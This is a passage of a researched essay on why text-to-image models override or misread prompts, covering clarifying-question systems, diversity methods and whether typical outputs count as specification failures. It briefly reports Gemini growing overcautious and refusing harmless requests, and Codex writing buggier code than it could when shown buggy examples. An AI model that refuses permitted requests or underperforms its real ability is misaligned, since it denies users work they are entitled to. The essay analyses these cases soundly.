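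Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to what to ask. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024), Hahn, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind built three systems that also take importance into account. In each, a language model turns the prompt into a "belief graph", which lists things that might appear in the picture, their features and their relations to each other, with a probability and an importance score for each. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 9% chance that the food is American and a 35% chance that there is a fork. Users can edit the graph directly.

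The systems differ in how they choose questions. One multiplies importance by uncertainty and asks about whatever scores highest. Another gives the graph to a language model, which writes the question. The last gives a language model only the conversation so far and some principles for good questions, such as not asking for information it already has.

Hahn and colleagues tested the systems on simulated users who had a target picture in mind. After 15 questions, the system that didn't use the graph to choose questions did best on nearly every automatic measure. On one measure of how well the picture matched a full description of the target, its scores on three sets of pictures rose from 0.298 to 0.775, from 0.371 to 0.662, and from 0.353 to 0.955. Hahn and colleagues write in the abstract that scores at least doubled, but the second rose to only about 1.8 times its starting value.

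The human ratings are weaker evidence than they first appear. Hahn and colleagues report that people preferred pictures from the question-asking systems to those from the plain generator in more than 80% of cases. But raters ranked four pictures, three of them from question-asking systems, so picking at random would favour those systems 75% of the time. One of the three came first 78% to 87% of the time when raters judged content, depending on the set of pictures, and 84% to 97% of the time when they judged style.

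Wen and colleagues also multiply importance by uncertainty, but their system shows example pictures as answers, so the user only has to recognise the right option, not describe it. If someone requests "an app icon for hiking", the system might ask what the main element should be and show a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. The examples start from the same noise, so they should differ mainly in the feature being asked about.

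The formula for choosing questions mattered less than asking questions at all. On the 29 design tasks, a language model that asked questions without the formula reached a similarity of 0.596, compared with 0.613 with the formula and 0.471 for the original prompts. In a separate study, 128 people made pictures of their own choosing. Those who used the system rated their results 19.8% closer to what they had intended than those who wrote prompts by hand did. However, the system also wrote the final prompts, so some of the improvement could come from better prompt writing rather than better knowledge of what people wanted.

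### Learning to ask better questions

A language model doesn't automatically ask useful questions. When Pranav M R and colleagues let Qwen3-8B ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered only 27.7% of the details, although perfect questions could have recovered them all. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on many conversations with a simulated user, who had the full description but answered only what was asked. Training made the model more likely to ask questions that recovered more details.

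After training, the model recovered 78.2% of the details. It still recovered only 13.6% when it asked no questions, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses. When it could end the conversation itself, it usually asked too few questions and recovered less.

The researchers then tested both versions with 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

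| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first prompt. Training nearly doubled the gain, but both gains are small on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Participants had written a median of 74 words before the first question, which left less to ask about than a prompt like "salmon" would.

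Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner with the trained model because they felt they had already said enough. People may also have found its questions tiring. When the number of questions was the same, the trained model's were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer.

Looking at a photograph also gives people an unusually definite intent. Wen and colleagues found that questions helped some people discover preferences they couldn't express at first. For those people, the options a system offers may partly shape the intent it is meant to infer. If it offers only a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail, fewer people may think to ask for a heron.

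Asking the user what they meant helps only if the image model can use the answer. Mehrabi and colleagues tested clarifying questions with two versions of DALL-E, using ambiguous prompts. Adding people's answers made the pictures more faithful to the intended meaning overall, but less faithful for some kinds of prompt, such as "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate", where the plate could be in her hands or on the shelf. The models also did badly on prompts like "The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat", even after the user had explained who was eating whom.

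### Correcting a picture

People often notice what they left out of a prompt only when they see the result. Conversational editing lets the user reply to a picture, and the system then changes that picture instead of starting again. The picture becomes part of the context, and the reply rules out some of the things the user might have meant. For example, replying "No, live ones" to a picture of fillets rules out every kind of fillet. Similarly, favorite_Bonsai could have replied that they meant the game.

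*CLARA* (2026) combines image editing with questions to the user. The user supplies a vague goal, such as "clean the room", and a picture of the room, which makes the goal easier to interpret because it shows the objects involved. A chatbot asks which objects to move and where to put them, then writes specific instructions, for example to put the books on the left shelf and the pens in the top drawer. Other software separates the objects, rearranges them and fills in the gaps.

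Editing still takes several attempts. In a survey by Hahn and colleagues, 55% of 143 regular users said the number of attempts they needed frustrated them frequently or very frequently. A correction also fails if the model can't draw what the user asks for, as happened with the full glass of wine.

### Showing different pictures

A system can also show several pictures and let the user choose, which works as long as one of them is right. In the running example, four independent samples include a live fish 87% of the time at 60/40, but only about 17% of the time if guidance shifts the split to roughly 95/5. The user would then need about 44 pictures to get back to 87%.

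The system could list possible scenes in advance and let the user pick one, as Mehrabi and colleagues had language models do for ambiguous prompts. The small models they used in 2022 were better at writing a clarifying question than at listing scenes, perhaps because a list requires the model to generate all the main readings itself.

Other methods increase variety without identifying any readings. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the starting noise and leaves the prompt and the generator unchanged. The software generates four pictures, measures how alike they are, and works backwards through the generator to find small changes in the noise that would make them differ more. It repeats this several times, with limits to protect picture quality and keep the noise about as strong as ordinary noise.

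They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct pictures in a set. Four identical pictures score 1, and four with nothing in common score 4. The table also includes an earlier method that starts with 64 candidates and selects four varied ones.

| Generator | Ordinary noise | Four selected from 64 | Adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 2.00 | 2.77 | 4.00 |
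| Flux.1 schnell | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.75 |

A score that predicts human ratings rose slightly for SDXL-Turbo and fell slightly for Flux. The perfect Vendi score of 4.00 is less impressive because the software adjusted the noise using the same image features that the score uses. But SDXL-Turbo's variety also rose from 0.262 to 0.457 on DreamSim, a measure the software didn't use.

The adjustments mostly affected the coarse pattern of the noise. Strengthening that pattern slightly at the start, with no further adjustment, also raised the Vendi score, to 2.14 for SDXL-Turbo and 2.21 for Flux. Pfrommer and colleagues had found that noise without its coarse pattern tends to produce a central, conventional composition. These results suggest that much of the difference between samples comes from the coarse pattern.

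Longer prompts don't remove the problem. Harrington and colleagues found that Flux still produced pictures that were too alike when prompts averaged 67 words, although adjusting the noise helped with these prompts too. Expanding a prompt may therefore specify a sensible scene but still give the user four versions of much the same picture.

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, also adjust the noise, but without generating finished pictures. They use the model's first estimate of each picture, which already contains its rough layout and main colours. They record the similarity of each pair of estimates in a grid and maximise the grid's determinant, a single number that grows as the whole set becomes more varied. For two pictures with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. For larger sets, it also captures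 repetition that comparing two pictures at a time can miss. A penalty keeps each estimate close to its original version.

A toy dataset illustrates the method's aim. In it, 80% of the points form an inner ring of eight clusters and 20% form an outer ring of eight. Ordinary guidance produced only the inner ring, while the method reached all 16 clusters. The gains on real models were much smaller. For sets of five pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, the Vendi score, which measures diversity, rose from 4.25 to 4.40, and two measures of quality fell slightly.

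Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that ordinary samples are nearly identical, because a score of 4.25 out of 5 means they are mostly distinct. Harrington and colleagues' ordinary samples scored about 2 out of 4. The two papers used different generators and prompts, and may calculate similarity differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety was useful. They generated pictures of 37 breeds of cats and dogs and used them, with one real photograph per breed, to train a program to recognise the breeds. Its accuracy was 54.2% with pictures from their method and 52.2% with ordinary samples. With eight real photographs per breed, the two accuracies were equal.

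A high variety score doesn't mean the pictures differ in the way the user needs. Four pictures of fillets in completely different kitchens could score close to 4. A set with two nearly identical fillets and two nearly identical live fish would score about 2, but would be far more useful to someone who wanted a live fish.

### When Gemini added the wrong variety

Google's Gemini app produced variety that users didn't want. In February 2024, Google launched a feature that generated pictures of people, then paused it within three weeks. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people.

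Google tried to correct for typical output by tuning Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see that range. This is a reasonable inference when the prompt doesn't specify an ethnicity, since models of the time had strong defaults.

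Raghavan said the failure happened because the tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range of people, and because the model became too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. He said users should get what they ask for when they specify "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or when they ask for people in a particular historical setting. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more thorough testing.

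Raghavan's post doesn't specify whether Google did the tuning by retraining the model, rewriting users' prompts or both. In terms of the formula, the system had a reasonable estimate of intent for people walking dogs and applied it to prompts where it was wrong. Checking whether a prompt mentions ethnicity isn't enough to fix this, because neither "a Viking" nor "a football player" mentions it. The system needs enough historical knowledge to recognise that the user left ethnicity open only when asking for the football player.

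## Specification failure or property of the objective

Gemini's Vikings are easy to classify as a specification failure, because Google optimised the app to show a range of people and some users wanted something else. Typical pictures are harder to classify. As far as anyone knows, nobody tuned Stable Diffusion to draw fillets, and an ideal model that drew them 60% of the time would be doing exactly what its training rewarded.

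Some of the disagreement is about what "specification failure" means. The term can refer to a flaw in the objective, if likelihood was the wrong thing to maximise. It can refer to a flaw in the training pairs, if the objective was suitable but developers used captioned photographs when they needed requests paired with pictures that satisfied them. It can also refer to a flaw in the prompt, if the user specified too little.

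"Inherent" is also ambiguous. It may describe the ideal model, which has the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, or only the models people actually build. If 60% of the images with a given caption show fillets and 40% show something else, that mix is inherent in the ideal model. Returning fillets every time is not inherent in it, because that would make the loss infinite, but guidance or preference tuning can bring a real model close to doing so.

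### Predicting the web or following instructions

The best-known argument for blaming the objective is about language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) calls the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token on a web page, while its users wanted it to follow their instructions.

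"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that people preferred the answers of a small version of GPT-3, trained further using human feedback, to those of the original, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers). When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. If GPT-3 had simply lacked ability, people should have preferred the far larger model's answers to the small one's.

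Likelihood training on captions is open to the same criticism. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the problem "objective mismatch" and adds that, for many tasks, nobody can write down what the user wants as a target to optimise. Image generation is one of these tasks, because no formula specifies the salmon picture a particular user has in mind.

*Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, which introduces a collection of articles by Janus, a writer on language models, describes models like GPT-3 as simulators of whatever process produced the text they are continuing. It adds that they usually have too little information to settle on one process. Janus doesn't treat prediction as a failed attempt at helpfulness. Likewise, the caption "salmon" could come from an angler or a fishmonger, so a good simulator should give some probability to both kinds of picture. If an angler gets a fillet, the simulator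 has made no mistake. The angler has to supply the missing information, perhaps by writing a caption that only an angler would write.

A faithful predictor is more practical because it can still draw salmon either as a live fish or as food. A model that drew live fish at every mention of salmon would be useless to a fishmonger who needed a picture of fillets.

Users can only specify distinctions that appear in the training captions. If captions rarely give the time shown on a clock, writing a better prompt will do little to help someone who wants a clock at 2:35.

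### Requests that leave things out

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) argue in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that any description of reasonable length leaves out most of what a picture has to show. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a knife without mentioning one, and "a house with a tree to the left of it" could mean the viewer's left or the house's. They consider ambiguous prompts unavoidable and expect models to fill the gaps with correlations from their training data. On this account, users are not at fault, because they could not close all the gaps themselves.

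Hutchinson and colleagues also think developers have underspecified the task. "Text-to-image" means only that text goes in and a picture comes out. Given "a painting of a horse", a system could produce an image that looks like a painting, or a scene with a framed painting in it. Image-text pairs from the web don't resolve this ambiguity, because the text may describe what is visible or add background, such as a portrait sitter's date and place of birth.

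Hutchinson and colleagues suggest two ways to handle ambiguity. A system could make the picture as vague as the prompt, for example by drawing "a boss" as a stick figure or from behind, so that ideally the picture fits exactly the scenes the prompt does. But it is hard to imagine a good picture that could show either a whole salmon or a fillet, and they accept that double meanings often can't be reproduced visually. The system could instead return a varied set of pictures that covers the possible readings. That is more practical, but somebody has to decide which readings to include, and a set for "salmon run" could easily leave out the Splatoon game mode.

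An underspecified prompt is a good explanation of favorite_Bonsai's fillet. It doesn't explain why a model would draw 10:10 for "a clock showing 2:35", because that prompt specifies the time, even though it leaves many other details open.

### Models that don't understand

Some critics blame overridden prompts on the model's poor grasp of language. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, found that the system had particular trouble with compositionality, or deriving the meaning of a phrase from its parts. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022), Conwell and Ullman add that compositionality involves more than putting unfamiliar things together. DALL-E 2 could draw a baby radish in a tutu walking a poodle, but it was unreliable with simple relations between objects. They suggest that even infants seem to know something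 about relations that DALL-E 2 hadn't learned.

*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) found DALL-E 3 better but still not robust, especially with many objects and relations. The failure to draw a unicorn riding a man fits this diagnosis well. But the GPT 2.5 models drew every requested clock correctly in October 2026, so at least some of these failures are specific to particular models rather than inherent in image generation.

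Understanding the words better wouldn't help with a prompt that leaves the intended picture open. An expert on both fish and Splatoon who got only the words "salmon run" from a stranger would still have to guess whether the stranger meant the migration or the game mode.

Marcus and colleagues also note that the standard depends on the use. A graphic artist who chooses among ten candidates needs one good picture, whereas a safety-critical system has to be right far more often. In the running example, 99% of sets of ten from an ideal model would include a live fish, so the artist would hardly notice a problem that ruins 60% of single pictures.

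### Whether a loss has to express what people want

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects an assumption behind much of this argument, that a loss function should describe the desired result. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he compares a loss function to a chisel, which shapes a statue but doesn't have to look like it. In one of his examples, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs starts by giving it treats for lifting its front paws, but doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake. Turner thinks asking whether GPT-3 should really minimise its predictive loss is similarly the wrong question.

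Turner writes mainly about AI systems that pursue goals, but the point also applies to image generators. Likelihood training on captions teaches a network what rivers, fish and fillets look like, and later training can build on that. If the finished system draws what people want, it doesn't matter that the first loss didn't include their preferences.

In an appendix, Turner quotes a stricter standard from another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger. Under this standard, an objective is "outer aligned" only if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. Likelihood on the invented captions fails this standard because the optimal model draws unwanted fillets 60% of the time. Turner could agree and correctly reply that nobody has to release the optimal model, but its behaviour still matters because a developer who stops after likelihood training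 is trying to release something close to it.

### The Codex test

People who disagree about the cause can still ask whether a system could have done better. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, describes a test for this in an appendix. The researchers expected Codex to continue buggy code with more buggy code, even when it could write correct code.

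Suppose a model outputs B when the user would prefer A. The model is misaligned with the user's intent if it is

- capable of outputting A, and
- capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Capable" here includes latent abilities that someone can bring out with a better prompt, by fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, or by altering the model's internals. It also includes any ability the model needs for another task it can do. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that meets neither could still be misaligned. The researchers admit in a footnote that the definition has various problems.

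The researchers tried the test on 158 programming problems, putting three worked examples before each one. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex's performance with correct examples showed that it could do better, which met the first condition. The researchers assumed the second condition was met because they thought a little fine-tuning would easily teach Codex to detect the instruction.

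*Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) adds that a system that fails through incompetence isn't misaligned. This distinction separates Marcus's complaint from Ouyang's. A model that can't draw a unicorn on a man's back under any prompt lacks an ability, while one that can but usually doesn't may have the wrong objective.

### Applying it to salmon and clocks

The running example is the clearest case for a specification failure. Everybody who types "salmon in the river" wants live fish, but an ideal model of the captions draws fillets 60% of the time. It can draw live fish, since it does so the other 40% of the time, and it can distinguish this prompt from a request for fillets, which is all it needs to identify what these users want. So it is misaligned, even though its training went perfectly.

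The conclusion is different for the real salmon picture. Nobody has shown whether the version of Stable Diffusion behind the LINE chatbot could draw a recognisable scene from Splatoon 2, though a few prompts naming the game would settle it. The second condition is the bigger obstacle. If some people who type *sāmonran* want the game and others want fish, no model that receives only the prompt can tell which they want. The name alone would be enough if nearly all of them want the game.

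The answer also depends on whether the system is a diffusion model alone or a chatbot that contains one. The diffusion model receives a single prompt, but the chatbot might have earlier messages about Splatoon. The chatbot could then meet the second condition even though the diffusion model doesn't.

When a model overrides a prompt, the user has already said what they want, so any uncertainty is about the model. MAI Image 2.5 set its clocks correctly once it had a drawing to copy, so under the generous definition it can draw the requested times. But there is no evidence that it can distinguish those times in text, since its clocks were the same whether or not the prompt specified a time. It would be risky to assume that a little fine-tuning would fix this, as the Codex researchers did with their instruction, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 learned almost nothing from extra clock images labelled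 with the time in ordinary text.

One model in Cazzaniga's pilot is a better candidate for misalignment. It printed the requested times in small date windows but left the hands at 10:10. It must have distinguished the times in some way to print them. If a drawing or a better prompt could get it to move the hands, it would meet both conditions.

The Codex researchers also had to rule out a simpler explanation, that buggy examples worsened the model's output because they were so unlike its training data. They thought this unlikely because GitHub, the source of the training code, contains plenty of poor code. The explanation is much more plausible for pictures, since a prompt such as "a butterfly is in a bee's hive" is unusual by design. Still, staged prompts improved FLUX's pictures without retraining, so the model already had some of the ability.

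### Changing one thing at a time

Another way to compare the diagnoses is to change one stage and keep the rest fixed, as the table does for three invented cases. In the first, everybody wants live fish, but 60% of the captioned pictures show fillets. In the second, people type only "salmon", and 60% want live fish while 40% want fillets. In the third, a model draws 10:10 for a prompt that specifies 2:35.

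| Only change | "Salmon in the river" | "Salmon" | "A clock showing 2:35" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User writes a more explicit prompt | Works if captions make the distinction | Works for those who do it | The time is already explicit |
| Developer rewrites the captions | Depends on which pictures get more detail | Makes explicit prompts work better | Helps if captions give the right time and the model can learn from it |
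| Developer turns guidance off | 60% fillets | The captions' own mix | Probably makes it worse |
| Developer tunes on ratings | Nearly always live fish | Nearly always live fish | Helps only if the model sometimes draws 2:35 |
| System infers intent | Works | Needs context or a question | Nothing about the time to infer |

Adding detail to captions can shift what a model draws for a plain prompt in either direction. Suppose 60 pictures of fillets and 40 of live fish all have the same plain caption. If new captions add the word "fillet" to nine in ten of the fillet pictures, 6 fillets and 40 fish keep the plain caption, so an ideal model draws only 13% fillets for the plain prompt. If the new captions instead add "live" to nine in ten of the fish pictures, 60 fillets and 4 fish keep it, and the model draws 94% fillets. The pictures are the same in both cases, but the plain caption usually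 means a live fish in the first and a fillet in the second.

Ratings work very well when raters and users agree. If 90% of raters prefer live fish, tuning reduces the share of fillets from 60% to 14% even with a strong penalty (β = 1), and to almost zero at β = 0.1. When tastes differ, the same tuning works against the minority, so the 40% of users who want fillets when they type plain "salmon" would hardly ever get them.

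Tuning also can't get the model to produce a picture it never draws, since it only changes how often the model draws the pictures it already makes. In GRPO, if all the clocks in a group show 10:10, a reward for showing the correct time gives every picture the same score, so the model learns nothing from that group.

No single change fixes all three cases. The first is mostly a problem with the pairs, and several changes can compensate for it. In the second, the prompt lacks information that something outside the model has to supply. The third may need a more capable model. Each diagnosis is persuasive for the cases its supporters usually discuss.

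### Training on requests instead of captions

The table leaves out the case where developers keep the likelihood loss but replace the captioned pictures with requests, each paired with the picture the person wanted. This change would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the training pairs.

The proof that the loss is lowest when the model matches its data holds for any pairs of text and image, not just captioned images. An ideal model trained on requests paired with intended images would therefore reproduce p(intended image | request). If everybody who types "salmon in the river" wants live fish, it would always draw live fish. Always drawing live fish had an infinite loss on the captions, but its loss on the requests is zero. The 60/40 model, which gives live fish a probability of only 0.4, has a loss of 0.916 nats on the requests. The loss function is the same in both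 cases, so the unwanted fillets came from the training pairs.

Some prompts would still produce a mix of pictures. With plain "salmon", 60% of the intended pictures show live fish and 40% show fillets, so even the ideal model, which draws them in those proportions, has a loss of 0.673 nats. This loss comes from uncertainty about what the user intends, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it.

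Adding context to requests will lower the loss. Suppose half of the requests come from a recipe site, where 30% of users want live fish, and half from an angling site, where 90% do. The overall share is still 60%. A model that is given the site each request came from can reduce its average loss to 0.468 nats, and the chance that a picture matches what the user wanted rises from 52% to 70%. This is Janus's point about conditioning, applied to training pairs that include more context.

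Likelihood still isn't quite the right objective for a system that shows a single picture, because always drawing live fish would satisfy more of the people who type "salmon" than matching the mix of depictions in the training data. Developers wouldn't need to retrain the model, since software could choose the depiction to which the model assigns the highest probability. But everyone who typed "salmon" would then get the same kind of picture, so a system built to satisfy as many people as possible with one picture would return the typical one more often than a likelihood model does.

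When users see four pictures instead of one, independent draws from the 60/40 mix include what the user wanted 93% of the time, while four pictures of live fish satisfy the same 60% of users as one would. Whether the mix is a fault therefore depends partly on how many pictures each user sees.

### Objections to the argument

Changing the pairs changes the objective if the objective is defined to include the data as well as the loss. Ouyang and colleagues use this definition when they call language modelling misaligned, because they mean predicting tokens on web pages. On that definition they are right, and training on requests is a new objective. The distinction between loss and data still matters to an engineer, who could keep the training code but would need to collect different data.

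InstructGPT's training is a partial precedent. Before using any reward model, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good answers written by people. It also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions. In comparisons on prompts from OpenAI's customers, those versions won only 30% and 27% of the time against the baseline trained on the written answers. All three learned from example answers, so the choice of requests and answers seems to matter a great deal, although the collections also differed in other ways. The finished InstructGPT model won 73% of the time against the same baseline, so the later training on people's rankings also contributed to the improvement.

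A more practical objection is that nobody could collect the picture each person intended, because usually nobody has made it. Developers could substitute the pictures that users save or share, but people do that for many reasons. For example, favorite_Bonsai posted the picture of the fillet because it was funny, and a dataset built from shared pictures would have recorded it as a good answer to "salmon run". The argument about where the fault lies doesn't depend on collecting perfect pairs of prompts and intended pictures, but a real attempt to collect them would introduce its own errors.

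Marcus could add that a model won't necessarily learn from better pairs, which seems right. People often ask for pictures because no photograph exists, so unicorns riding men are probably more common in requests than in captions. But any particular odd request would still be rare, and the model would have to work it out from its parts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 couldn't learn the clocks from ordinary text, which suggests that a model might fail at this too.

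The pairs would also have to come from particular people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and say that their method aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers. They leave open how the model should behave when people disagree about the right answer. If anglers contributed most of the "salmon" requests to an image generator's training data, fishmongers would get the anglers' default picture.

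A mix of guesses may be a reasonable ideal for a model that can only output pictures, because it cannot ask what an ambiguous request means, as a person often would. If the system could also reply in words, and the training pairs included replies such as "the fish or the game?", training with the same likelihood loss would make it ask about as often as the people in the data did, which might be too often or not often enough.
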